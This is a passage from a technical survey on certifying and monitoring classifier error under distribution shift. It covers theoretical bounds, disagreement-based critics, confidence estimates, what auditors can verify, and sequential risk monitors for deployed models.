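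### A benchmark that needs no deployment labels

The matching test leaves a gap between the guaranteed error and the true error even when nothing has shifted. In the earlier example of two identical hospitals with 10% of labels wrong at random, λ is 0.20 and the guarantee for the best classifier is 0.30 plus ε, about three times its true error. Ordinary learning theory would give a guarantee close to 0.10.

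Stavropoulos proposes a different quantity for the learner to minimise, the *shift multiaccuracy error*:

SMAE(h) = the largest value, over f in H, of ε_T(h, f) − ε_S(f)

Here ε_T(h, f) is how often the model disagrees with f on target inputs, and ε_S(f) is the source error of f. Labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate both. If the quantity is close to zero or negative, the model disagrees with each classifier f on target inputs at most slightly more often than f is wrong on the source.

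The bound on target error takes two steps. Let g be the ideal joint classifier. By the triangle inequality, ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(g) + ε_T(h, g). By the definition above, ε_T(h, g) is at most ε_S(g) + SMAE(h). Since the two errors of g add up to λ,

ε_T(h) ≤ λ + SMAE(h)

Stavropoulos redefines TDS learning so that a learner may accept only if the shift multiaccuracy error is at most ε. This guarantees a target error of at most λ + ε, a bound that no longer has a separate term for the model's source error.

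To achieve this, he changes the training and keeps the matching test. The training uses an existing method from algorithmic fairness research to make the predictor *multiaccurate*, meaning that no classifier in the class can detect a systematic pattern in its mistakes. The shift multiaccuracy error is then at most the multiaccuracy error on the source plus the localised discrepancy for the whole class, which the matching test limits.

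The stronger guarantee can come with a worse classifier. In the example with 10% random label errors, suppose the class also contains the opposite of g. The opposite disagrees with g on every input and is wrong on 90% of source labels, so g has a shift multiaccuracy error of 0.10 and a bound of 0.30, as before. To reduce the shift multiaccuracy error to zero, a model has to disagree with g on at least 10% of inputs. A model that reverses g's answer at random 10% of the time has zero shift multiaccuracy error and a bound of 0.20, but its true error is 0.18, compared with 0.10 for g.

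The running time for linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs is still d^Õ(1/ε²). Stavropoulos also proves that algorithms that use the data only through averages, which include many common methods, need at least d^Ω(1/ε) time. For d = 1,600 measurements and ε = 0.1, d^(1/ε) is 1,600¹⁰, or about 10³². This only indicates the scale, because the constant in the exponent is unknown.

His main result on sample size uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels. If the complexity with m source inputs is at most ε, a number of samples proportional to m times a polynomial in 1/ε is enough. If it is well above ε, any learner needs at least on the order of √m samples, even when the source labels contain no mistakes.

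The proof reduces the test to a simpler check that the H-divergence is small, meaning that no single classifier in the class flags very different shares of source and target inputs. The example with two measurements showed that one such check is not enough, so the proof adds a second that gives weight only to target inputs the model flags. If the model flags patients whose second measurement is positive, the first measurement is never positive among flagged source patients and always positive among flagged target patients. The second check would detect this change, which comparing overall shares misses. The test also compares how often the model flags inputs in each setting.

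Stavropoulos also shows that the shift multiaccuracy error equals the largest amount by which the target error could exceed λ across all labellings of the target inputs. Therefore, no smaller number calculated from the same distributions could be added to λ to give a bound that holds for every labelling.

For the model with a cut-off of 0.75, the shift multiaccuracy error is 0.30. It is that high because the correct target cut-off could be 0.5, in which case the model would be wrong on half of target inputs and λ would be 0.20. The localised bound was 0.10 only under the assumption that source and target share the same correct rule, which rules out this case. An auditor who can't make that assumption can only use the bound of 0.30 + λ.

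The shift multiaccuracy error is 0.30 whether the target labels follow the source rule, follow the looser rule or are reversed, but the true target error ranges from 0.10 to 0.90 across these three cases. Any TDS learner, under either definition, would receive the same data in all three, so it would accept equally often.

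## Can unlabelled data bound the error of a deep network?

The tests in the previous section require simple comparison classes and source inputs with a convenient distribution, which rules out most image networks. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, accept an incomplete proof in exchange for a bound that a developer can calculate for a large network. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. They argue that if the critic can't disagree much on target inputs, the model's error probably hasn't risen much either.

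### Replacing the correct labels with a critic

The *disagreement discrepancy* between the model h and another classifier f is

Δ(h, f) = ε_T(h, f) − ε_S(h, f)

The localised discrepancy is the largest value of Δ over a set of candidates. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that one correct labelling rule, y*, applies in both settings. The model's error is then its rate of disagreement with y*, so

ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y*)

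Calculating Δ(h, y*) requires target labels, but unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate Δ(h, f) for any other classifier f. If Δ(h, f) for the critic f is at least as large as Δ(h, y*), substituting it gives an upper bound on the target error.

In the original cut-off example, Δ(h, y*) is 0.05. The best critic has a discrepancy of 0.25, which gives the same bound of 0.30 as comparing the model with every other cut-off.

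With real data, Rosenfeld and Garg train the critic on some of the inputs and measure its disagreements on others. For n_S held-out source examples and n_T held-out target inputs, their main theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + Δ(h, f) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_S × n_T) )

where the first two terms on the right are now measured on the held-out samples. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. A target input adds 1 to the total if the critic disagrees with the model, and 0 otherwise. A source example can add anything from −1 (the model is right and the critic disagrees) to +1 (the model is wrong and the critic agrees). That range is twice as wide, and squaring it produces the factor of 4.

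With 5,500 inputs from each setting and 99% confidence, the margin is 0.046. For the linear classifiers with 1,600 features, the halved margin in the Ben-David bound was 4.7 with the same number of inputs. The new margin is much smaller because it covers only one critic, fixed before the measurement begins. It doesn't cover the possibility that another classifier has a larger discrepancy.

### Why the bound is only "almost" provable

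The theorem assumes that Δ(h, y*) is no larger than the discrepancy of the critic that training found. This could be false either because no critic in the class has a large enough discrepancy or because training missed the ones that do.

The target error equals the source error plus Δ(h, y*), so the assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error. Unlabelled data therefore can't confirm the assumption. In the cut-off example, reversing the target labels raises the true error to 0.90, but the critic's bound stays at 0.30.

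Rosenfeld and Garg exclude such changes by assuming a single labelling rule. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, extend the bound to cases where the rules differ by adding the joint error λ, but set λ to zero in practice because calculating it requires target labels. Stavropoulos also includes λ and uses the largest discrepancy in the whole class, so his bound doesn't depend on how well a critic is trained.

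Target labels, once available, can sometimes confirm the assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg tested it on shifts with at least 500 target examples, allowing a one-in-a-million chance of error. They confirmed it for 55.7% of these shifts with their larger class of critics and for 25.7% with a smaller class. The test was inconclusive for the rest.

The argument for the assumption is that nobody chose the correct labels to make this particular model fail. Rosenfeld and Garg also cite evidence that a linear classifier on a deep network's internal features can often do well in a new setting. If so, the correct rule is probably close to a fairly simple function of those features, and a search for the most damaging simple function should find one at least as damaging as the correct rule.

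This is reasonable for a model that moves between hospitals with consistent labels, but less convincing for a spam filter, because spammers choose their messages to get past it.

### Training the critic to disagree

Training a critic to agree with the model on source inputs is ordinary classification, with the model's answers as the labels. Training it to disagree is also simple for a yes-or-no model, since the developer can reverse the model's answers and use those as labels. With more than two classes, any answer except the model's counts as disagreement, so there is no single label to train on. The developer also can't train the critic on the number of disagreements directly because, as with domain classifiers, the count doesn't show how to adjust the critic to improve it.

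In 2020, Chuang and colleagues minimised the logarithm of the probability that the critic assigns to the model's prediction. This loss has no lower limit. Cutting that probability from 0.51 to 0.49 can change the critic's prediction but lowers the loss by only 0.04, while cutting it to one in a million lowers the loss by about 13. A critic can therefore reach a very low average loss by assigning near-zero probability to the model's prediction on a few inputs and matching the model's predictions on all the others.

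Rosenfeld and Garg's loss uses the critic's scores for each class, where y is the model's answer:

loss = log₂( 1 + exp( score for y − average score for the other classes ) )

The loss is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the critic agrees with the model. The average loss is therefore an upper limit on the rate of agreement, so a critic with a low average loss must disagree often. The loss is also convex in the scores, which makes it easier to minimise. In their experiments, it produced larger discrepancies on average than two earlier losses, from Chuang and colleagues and from Pagliardini and colleagues.

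However, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that minimising this loss does not always maximise the discrepancy when there are more than two classes. If an input is more common in the target than in the source, the critic should disagree with the model on it, because disagreeing gains more on the target than it loses on the source. But with ten classes, for example, the combined training loss is lowest when the critic agrees, unless the input is at least 1.8 times as common in the target.

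Marchant and colleagues propose −ln(1 − p) instead, where p is the probability the critic gives to the model's answer. They prove that this loss finds the largest discrepancy in the limit of infinite data, if the critic can be any function. The proof doesn't cover linear critics, which both they and Rosenfeld and Garg used. For yes-or-no models, the old and new losses are equivalent.

The proposed formula is algebraically the same as a loss that Rosenfeld and Garg attribute to Pagliardini and colleagues. Rosenfeld and Garg found that loss slightly worse than their own, but Marchant and colleagues found the opposite, with their loss giving the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. Differences in implementation might explain the conflict. A cautious developer could train critics with both losses and keep the critic that gives the larger discrepancy.

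A better search for critics raises the bound, so the original bound may have been tight partly because its critics weren't good enough. In one of Marchant and colleagues' tests, on small photographs with altered contrast, the true error was 0.33. The bound was 0.94 with the original loss and 1.00, which is vacuous, with their loss.

### How much the critic can see

Rosenfeld and Garg keep the deployed network fixed and train only a linear layer, the critic, on top of it. The critic's inputs are either the network's internal features, usually hundreds or thousands of them, or its logits, the scores the network gives each class before converting them to probabilities. A critic that uses the features can usually disagree with the network in more ways, so its bound is more likely to hold but is also looser.

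A critic that takes only logits as input must give the same output for any two inputs with the same logits. Suppose a network gives some images of ill patients at a new hospital exactly the same logits as images of healthy patients at the old one. The critic can't disagree with the network about the ill patients without also disagreeing about the healthy ones, so the bound can completely miss the network's error on the ill patients.

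Rosenfeld and Garg also tried keeping only the directions in which the features vary most. As they kept fewer directions, the bounds got smaller and eventually became false for many shifts. They noticed that critics with too few directions learned slowly and unevenly, and used this to create a score for detecting when a class of critics is too restricted. The score is the critic's highest rate of agreement on the source, divided by the sum of all the rises and falls in its agreement up to that point. It was roughly linearly related to how far the bound lay above the true error, but no theorem guarantees this will hold on a new shift.

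### Estimates from confidence and agreement

Several simpler methods estimate target error without trying to bound it. Guillory and colleagues tested two. *Average confidence* estimates accuracy as the average probability the model gives its chosen answers. *Difference of confidences* takes the source accuracy and subtracts the fall in that average from source to target data.

*Average thresholded confidence* sets a cut-off so that the share of source examples with confidence below it equals the source error. The estimated target error is the share of target inputs below the same cut-off. For example, suppose a model is wrong on 10% of source images, and 10% of all source images have confidence below 0.7. The cut-off is then 0.7, and if 25% of the new hospital's images fall below it, the estimated error there is 25%.

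*Agreement-on-the-line*, which Baek and colleagues proposed in 2022, estimates target accuracy using a collection of models. On many shifts, the models' target accuracies plotted against their source accuracies lie close to a straight line after a standard rescaling. The rates at which pairs of models agree on target and source data, rescaled the same way, lie close to a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

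All these estimates depend on a pattern continuing to hold. A network's confidence may match its accuracy on source data but not on target data, and several models can agree because they have learned the same mistake. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that a developer who relies on such a method implicitly assumes that whatever made it work on past shifts will hold for the next one.

### How often the critic's bound held

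Rosenfeld and Garg ran tests on 11 collections of images. Most showed everyday objects, with shifts such as from photographs to sketches or from one breed of animal to another. One contained satellite images from different years, and another tissue slides from different hospitals. They trained networks with five methods, two of which were domain-adversarial, meaning they made source and target features hard to tell apart.

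The paper doesn't state the total number of tests, but its percentages fit 90 combinations of shift and training method without domain-adversarial training and 60 with it, or about 30 shifts for each training method. In the table, a limit holds if the estimated accuracy was no higher than the true accuracy. The middle two columns cover only networks without domain-adversarial training, and the critic's bounds use 99% confidence except where the margin is left out.

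| Method | Average gap from true accuracy | Share of limits that held | Share that held with domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% | 2% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 points | 17% | 2% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% | 18% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 75% |
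| Critic on logits, no margin | 8.3 points | 76% | 42% |

Average thresholded confidence gave the most accurate estimates on average, but it overestimated accuracy in 70% of the ordinary cases, by an average of 8.4 points. Confidence-based methods tended to overestimate more as true accuracy fell, which is when a warning would have mattered most. The comparison did not include agreement-on-the-line.

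The critic on logits seems to have failed only once in the 90 ordinary cases, by 0.1 points. Its bounds stayed informative even when accuracy fell by as much as 70 points. Some of the gap came from small samples. A few shifts had as few as 68 target images, and with 68 the margin is at least 0.18 however many source images there are.

The bound held in all 90 cases with the critic on features, but this is limited evidence about future shifts because the cases reuse the same 11 collections, which were not drawn at random. If the cases were independent random draws from all future deployments, the result would imply with 95% confidence that the bound fails in fewer than 3.3% of those deployments.

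Rosenfeld and Garg also made the simpler methods more cautious by lowering each method's accuracy estimates by an amount learned from ten collections, then tested the result on the eleventh. When they aimed for limits that hold 95% of the time, those from average thresholded confidence held 94.4% of the time, with an average gap of 15 points, the same as for the critic on logits. But when the limits failed, they overestimated accuracy by an average of 8.8 points. More data wouldn't correct those failures if the pattern the method relies on doesn't hold under the shift.

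### Why aligned features defeat the critic

Any critic can serve as a domain classifier that predicts "source" where the critic agrees with the model and "target" where it disagrees. If the critic's discrepancy is Δ, this classifier's accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2 on equal numbers of source and target inputs, so a discrepancy of 0.8 would give 90% accuracy. Domain-adversarial training is designed to make the domains hard to tell apart, so it also keeps the critic's discrepancy small, whatever the model's true error is.

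In the earlier example from Zhao and colleagues, a classifier using a representation that aligned the two domains had no source error but was wrong on every target input. Every critic that uses this representation disagrees with the classifier equally often in both domains, so the bound is 0 plus the margin, while the true target error is 1. An auditor would have to know how the developer trained the network before relying on the critic's result.

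### Later attempts to tighten and break the bound

Mishra and Liu tried to tighten the bound by changing how the critic treats inputs that are common in both settings. Rosenfeld and Garg's training pushes the critic to agree on these inputs because they occur in the source, but also to disagree because they occur in the target. Mishra and Liu use a domain classifier to reduce the pressure to disagree on target inputs that look like source inputs. For networks without domain-adversarial training and a critic on logits, this reduced the average gap from 15.3 to 11.9 points in their tests. However, the share of limits that held fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, when about 99% should hold at 99% confidence.

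Their theorem assumes that, within the overlap, the model's mistakes make up no larger a share of target inputs than of source inputs. The cut-off example violates this assumption because all of its target inputs lie in the overlap and the model is wrong on 10% of them, while its mistakes make up only 5% of source inputs. If the critic ignored the overlap completely, the bound would be 0.05, half the true error. The version that Mishra and Liu tested only reduces the weight of inputs in the overlap, so its bound could still hold here.

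Marchant and colleagues repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments with both the original loss and their own. The bounds were meant to fail very rarely, but they failed more often than that with either loss. Among networks with domain-adversarial training, the bound failed 13 times with the original loss and 6 times with the new one.

They also made tiny changes to target images, chosen to raise the model's error while keeping the critic in agreement with it. In one test on small photographs, run only once, changing half of the images raised the true error from 0.09 to 0.36. The bound rose only from 0.19 to 0.20 with the original loss and stayed at 0.29 with the new one. Across all the tests, the bound fell below the true error more often as they altered more images. The bound depends on the argument that nobody chose the target data to defeat the model, so it does not apply in such cases.

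### Language models

The critic's bound applies to a classifier with a fixed list of answers. Mishra and Liu included one such language task, using online comments, but left large language models to future work because free-form text needs a new definition of disagreement. Two long answers can mean the same thing in different words, or contradict each other because a single number differs.

*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) measures another signal that doesn't require labels: how spread out a model's internal representations are. It sorted questions from three datasets into groups with a known share of correct answers, and the spread was generally larger in groups where that share was higher. On one dataset, the spread for a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 0.076 when 30% of answers were correct to 0.089 when all were. For a model with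 1 billion parameters, it rose only from 0.190 to 0.194. The scale depends on the model, so a developer would need labelled examples to convert a spread into an accuracy.

A model's confidence also becomes less reliable when the task changes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests ways of making a reasoning model's stated confidence match its accuracy, and reports that their statistical guarantee no longer holds when the data shift. One version worked well on data similar to its calibration data. When it was calibrated on one mathematics dataset and tested on another, it did worse than the raw probabilities the model gave to its own words.

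*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines unmeasured differences between datasets. It used a standard set of mathematics problems and two altered versions, one with new numbers and one whose problems required different reasoning. An estimate that adjusted only for observed differences was too optimistic on both versions, and more so on the one requiring different reasoning. The paper's bound lets the user choose how strong the unobserved differences could be. The worst case reached the true performance once the assumed strength was high enough, but a user without labels has to justify that strength in another way, such as by comparing it with the observed differences.

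## What can be checked once a system is in use?

Suppose a developer sells an X-ray model to a new hospital with a certificate that its error there is at most 0.10. The certificate uses the Ben-David bound, which adds a source error of at most 0.03, a discrepancy of at most 0.05 (including the sampling margin) and a joint error λ of at most 0.02. An auditor has the model, the labelled source data and many unlabelled images from the hospital. The table shows what the auditor can do about each part of the claim, and about covariate shift and overlap, two assumptions that other bounds use instead of λ.

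| Part of the claim | What the auditor can do without target labels | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | Verify it | Rerun the model on held-out source examples |
| Held-out examples were random and unused | Mostly trust it | Look for gaps in the developer's records |
| Deployment sample is random | Verify it | Draw the sample from the hospital's own logs |
| Model belongs to the stated class | Verify it | Inspect the model's structure and weights |
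| Upper limit on the discrepancy | Only refute it, for most classes | Look for two classifiers with a larger change in disagreement |
| Upper limit on λ | Trust it | Ask an expert whether the labelling rules match |
| Covariate shift | Trust it | Compare the hospitals' written labelling instructions |
| Overlap, with a largest weight W | Only refute it | Find a region far more common in deployment |
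| Deployment will stay as it was sampled | Trust it | Repeat the checks later |

An auditor who can only query the model can sometimes show that it falls outside the stated class. For example, a linear classifier changes its answer at most once along any straight line through the input space. If three inputs, in order along a line, get the answers yes, no and yes, the model isn't linear.

The auditor also needs dated records of when the developer chose the class, because the sampling margin is valid only if nobody used the sample to choose it. A very small class can also hide the problem. A class that contains only the deployed model, for example, has a discrepancy of 0, but its λ includes the model's unknown target error.

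The discrepancy is hard to check because it is a maximum, so any pair of classifiers gives only a lower limit on it. Simple classes such as cut-offs are an exception, and the accept-or-reject tests can also help when the source inputs have a convenient distribution. λ is hard to check because it requires labels from both hospitals. It is a minimum, so an auditor with those labels could get an upper limit by training any one classifier in the class, measuring its two error rates on fresh examples and adding them up. But the auditor could also use the labels to measure the deployed model's error directly.

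Samples can refute a stated limit W on the weights. Suppose a region chosen in advance contains 20% of 10,000 deployment images and none of 10,000 source images. With 95% confidence, images in that region are at least 500 times as common in deployment as in the source, which contradicts a claim that W is 11. Samples can't prove or strictly disprove overlap, because they can miss a small region, and a region with no source examples might still have a tiny source probability. Overlap can be verified when it follows from how the data were assembled, for instance when the target patients are a subgroup of the source patients.

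### Labelling a random sample instead

The auditor could instead draw 600 of the hospital's images at random and pay radiologists to label them. For n labelled cases and confidence 1 − δ, the Hoeffding margin is

√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

which is 0.05 for 600 cases and 95% confidence. If the model is wrong on 18 of the images, or 3%, its error at the hospital is below 0.08, so the developer's claim of 0.10 holds. If it is wrong on 96 of them, or 16%, its error is above 0.11 and the claim is false. An auditor who wants limits in both directions at once, as in the version of the inequality that Ben-David and colleagues print, needs about 738 labels.

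This calculation works for any shift, including reversed labels, because it doesn't use the source data. It requires a random sample, correct labels and a model that nobody chose or adjusted using those images. It covers only the period when the hospital took the images, so the last row of the table still applies.

The number of labels needed depends on the precision the auditor wants, not on the size of the model or the number of pixels. A margin of 0.025 takes about 2,400 labels, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 15,000. For a model that makes very few mistakes, other inequalities give tighter bounds than Hoeffding's. For example, if the model makes no mistakes on 600 random images, its error is below 0.005 with 95% confidence.

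### When do source data stop helping?

Labelled deployment cases can also be used for training, and Ben-David and colleagues worked out when they make the source data unnecessary. Their learner puts weight α on its error on m_T labelled target examples and 1 − α on its source error. With unlimited source data, their simplified limit on how far the result falls short of the best target classifier is

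2α × √(d/m_T) + 2(1 − α) × A

where d is the VC dimension and A is the sum of the discrepancy, its margin and λ. This is a weighted average of two numbers, 2√(d/m_T) and 2A, so the learner should put all the weight on whichever is smaller. Target data alone are best once m_T exceeds d/A². For values chosen to resemble the Amazon reviews, d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, this happens at about 3,130 labelled target reviews. Beyond that point, in their analysis, even an infinite number of source reviews makes the bound worse.

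The threshold is sensitive to its inputs. Halving A would quadruple the threshold. Ben-David and colleagues also dropped the constants and a logarithm from the sampling term, and restoring the constants alone would raise the threshold to about 100,000. At 3,130 reviews the limit is 1.43, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1, so the threshold shows which data to prefer but not how well the classifier will do.

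*Best-Effort Adaptation* (Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri, 2023) studies learners with a moderate number of target labels and many more source labels. It shows that, under some assumptions, giving every source example the same weight can lead to a better bound than training on the target examples alone. With labels from both domains, learners can also measure the largest rise in any classifier's actual loss from source to target, which replaces both the unlabelled discrepancy and λ.

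Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, consider a learner that has data from several hospitals and must produce a classifier for a new one. The classifier has to do about as well there as the worst classifier with low error at every source hospital. They prove that a small labelled sample from the new hospital doesn't reduce the worst-case amount of source data needed. The sample starts to help only when it is nearly large enough to learn from by itself. Learning from the new hospital's data alone takes roughly (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² labels for an allowed excess error of ε. With d = 1,601, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is about 640,000 labels, up to a constant factor. Checking a finished model's error to within 0.05 takes only 600 labels, because the checker doesn't have to search the whole class.

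### Why the labels may be missing

The most obvious reason is the labor required. At the standard used in Hanoi, where five radiologists read each test image, 600 labels would take 3,000 readings. If the hospital wants separate guarantees for different groups of patients, each group needs its own 600 cases.

Some labels don't exist when the model makes its prediction. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) test a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die within 14 days, so the label for a patient who survives arrives at least two weeks after the prediction. A lender may wait years to learn whether a loan will be repaid. By then the labels describe applicants from years ago, and the lender may have replaced the model.

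Other labels never appear because of decisions made using the model. A lender learns whether applicants would repay only if it lends to them. If it approves 70% of applicants and 5% of those default, the model is wrong on at least 3.5% of all applicants, and on as many as 33.5% if every rejected applicant would have repaid. More data on approved applicants wouldn't narrow this range.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) narrows the possible range of a rejected applicant's probability of default by assuming that outcomes change gradually. The probability may differ by at most L_x for each unit of distance between two applicants, and by at most L_θ for each unit of distance between the parameters of two deployed models. Suppose 10% of approved applicants of one kind default, L_x is 0.5, and a rejected applicant is at a distance of 0.2 from them. The rejected applicant's probability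 of default is then between 0 and 0.20. If the lender has since changed its model by a distance of 0.1 and L_θ is 1, the upper end rises to 0.30. The lender has to estimate default rates separately for each model it has used, and it can't confirm either constant for people it never lent to. It could instead approve a small random share of the applicants the model would reject and observe how many default, but it would have to accept the losses.

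Measuring rare failures takes more labels than measuring total error. To estimate the share of pneumonia cases a model misses to within 0.05, an auditor needs about 600 images with pneumonia. At the NIH's pneumonia rate of 1.2%, finding that many means labelling about 50,000 random images. Showing that a failure occurs in fewer than one case in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labelled cases with no failures.

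An automatic labeller can reduce this work, but some of its labels are wrong. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) studies when testers can stop looking for failures they haven't seen yet. In one experiment, the stopping procedure needed an average of 3,045 true labels without the automatic labeller. A method that used a few true labels to correct the labeller's errors needed 896, though it examined more cases in total. Another method, which used a true label whenever the labeller's confidence was low, needed 3,297, which was more than without the labeller.

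### Monitoring with a stream of labels

A hospital that gets labels regularly can track the model's error instead of checking it once. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test for this. Before deployment, it sets an upper limit U on the source error. It then updates a lower limit L_t on the model's average error in deployment after each new label (or batch of labels), and raises an alarm when

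L_t > U + tolerance

With a tolerance of 0.05, the test ignores any change in the inputs that raises the error by less than 5 percentage points. It can be used even if labels arrive late and the deployment distribution keeps changing, but it still relies on independent cases and requires a bounded loss, such as 0-1 loss.

To allow for repeated checks, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a *confidence sequence*, a series of limits that all hold at once with a stated probability, however long the monitoring lasts. One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1, can't go into debt, and bets that the error is above some value. The odds are fair or unfavourable if the error isn't above that value, so in that case the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the gambler does reach $20, whoever is monitoring the system can conclude that the error is above that value.

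In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on handwritten digits, set the tolerance at 10 percentage points, and tested the network on several altered versions of the digits. Only shifting the digits to one side consistently did enough harm to raise an alarm, although a person would arguably find it the mildest change.

The test controls the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It gives no general guarantee of how soon it will detect a real problem, and it can take a long time because it uses a lifetime average. Suppose a model has an error of 0.10 for its first 10,000 cases, and the error then jumps to 0.30. The average doesn't pass 0.15 until about 3,300 cases later, and the alarm comes later still because the lower limit also has to pass 0.15.

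A hospital can start a new test at every case, so that earlier successes don't make new mistakes harder to detect. The guarantee then becomes an average wait of at least 1/δ cases before a false alarm. With δ = 0.05 that is only 20 cases, so the hospital would need a much smaller δ. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) also uses betting. Its method controls false alarms under an unknown shift and, under some conditions, limits how long it takes to detect a violation.

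The absence of either kind of alarm does not certify that the deployment error is acceptable, because the monitor may have received too few labels to detect a problem. To certify this, the hospital needs an upper limit on the deployment error, which it can get from the same type of confidence sequence.

### Stretching a few labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add unlabelled cases to this kind of monitoring. A second model guesses their labels, and the true labels correct its bias. In its simplest form, the estimate of the deployed model's error is

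(error on unlabelled cases, using guessed labels) + (error on labelled cases, using true labels) − (error on labelled cases, using guessed labels)

Suppose the average guessed error rate is 8% on the unlabelled images and 9% on the labelled ones, but the true rate on the labelled images is 12%. The guesses there are 3 points too low, so the estimate adds 3 points to the 8% and gives 11%. If both groups of images come from the same distribution, the estimate is right on average, however bad the guesses are. Better guesses make it less noisy. Zhang and colleagues use only past data to adjust how much the estimate relies on the guesses, so the limit on false alarms still holds.

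The savings in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues were modest. In one test, they gradually added noise to photographs, with one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error passed the allowed level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas at about step 800. A monitor with no labels raised no alarm in the period tested. In another test, a small language model began to receive harder questions. Its error passed the allowed level at step 280, and the two methods with labels raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530. Most of these tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would delay the alarms further.

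### Alarms without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing labels with a second model that predicts where the deployed model will make large errors. Suppose the second model flags 9 of every 100 source cases, of which 7 are large errors and 2 are false flags. If it later flags 20 of every 100 deployment cases, and at most 2 of those are false flags, then at least 18 must be large errors.

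Their limit on false alarms depends on that assumption about false flags, which nobody can check without labels. Amoukou and colleagues say the assumption doesn't always hold exactly. They tested it by leaving some groups out of the training data and gradually adding them back in deployment. On the source data, they chose cut-offs that kept false flags below 20% of all flags. In deployment, the share was almost always below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%. These tests changed which cases appeared but used labels from the same datasets, so they don't show what would happen if a hospital changed its labelling rule.

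Nguyen and colleagues monitor a deployed model by comparing it with many slightly different versions of itself. They train the last layer of the network to give a range of plausible scores, and draw the versions from that range. On repeated samples of held-out source inputs, they record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the model. In deployment, they compute the same rate on new inputs and raise an alarm if it is higher than, say, 95% of the recorded rates. The monitor doesn't need to keep the training data, which may contain private medical records.

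If the inputs haven't changed, each check has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with repeated checks. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the method detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, but only under assumptions about how the inputs and labels change.

| Monitor | True labels from deployment | What it controls | What the user must trust |
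|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Yes | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | That the labelled cases represent the rest |
| Zhang and colleagues | A few | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | That labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution |
| Amoukou and colleagues | None | Chance of ever raising a false alarm, under their assumption | That false flags don't become more common |
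| Nguyen and colleagues | None | Chance of a false alarm at each check, if nothing has changed | That harmful shifts cause more disagreement |

Monitors that don't use labels cannot detect a change in the labelling rule when the inputs stay the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes this as a mathematical limit that better engineering cannot remove. These monitors can still be useful for deciding when to collect more labels. For example, a hospital could label a few images every week and several hundred after an alarm.

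### What makes a certificate out of date?

A certificate covers one model, and developers often change their models. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) lists retraining, compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, and unannounced changes by companies that provide models over the internet. Any of these can make a model worse. Checking whether a change has done so requires labels only for the cases on which the old and new models disagree, because when they give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong. The paper reports that the two models agree on 80% to 99.9% of cases in realistic updates.

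If the new model disagrees with the old one on at most 2% of cases, its error can be at most 0.02 higher, and checking this takes no labels. A certificate that the old model's error is at most 0.08 then implies a limit of 0.10 for the new model on the same distribution of cases. When the models disagree more often, labels can show which one is right. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring the change in error to within 0.01 takes about 60,000 random cases, but if the models agree on 95% of them, only the other 3,000 or so need labels.

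A customer can check for unannounced changes to a model by saving a random sample of inputs with the model's answers, then sending the same inputs again later. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input unless it is changed, and none of 300 saved answers differs, the customer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the model's answers to similar inputs have changed.

The people who use a model can also change the data. Suppose doctors give extra care to patients whom a model flags as likely to die, and more of those patients survive. Those survivors then count as the model's mistakes, although its warnings may have saved them. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* cites an argument that an effective model should change the world around it, so a shift can be a sign that the model is working. Labels collected after deployment measure the model's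 error under conditions the model has influenced, and the error could change if the doctors stopped acting on its warnings.

An adversary can quickly make a valid certificate useless. Suppose a random sample shows that a spam filter is wrong on 1% of messages. A spammer who learns which messages get through can send only those, and the filter will be wrong on all of that spammer's messages. Neither labels sampled before the attack nor a small distance measured before it limits this error. Dwork and colleagues allow an adversary to choose the new setting, but their guarantee is only relative, because it allows the learner to fail there if some classifier that fits all of the source data also fails there.

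### Models that can recognise a test

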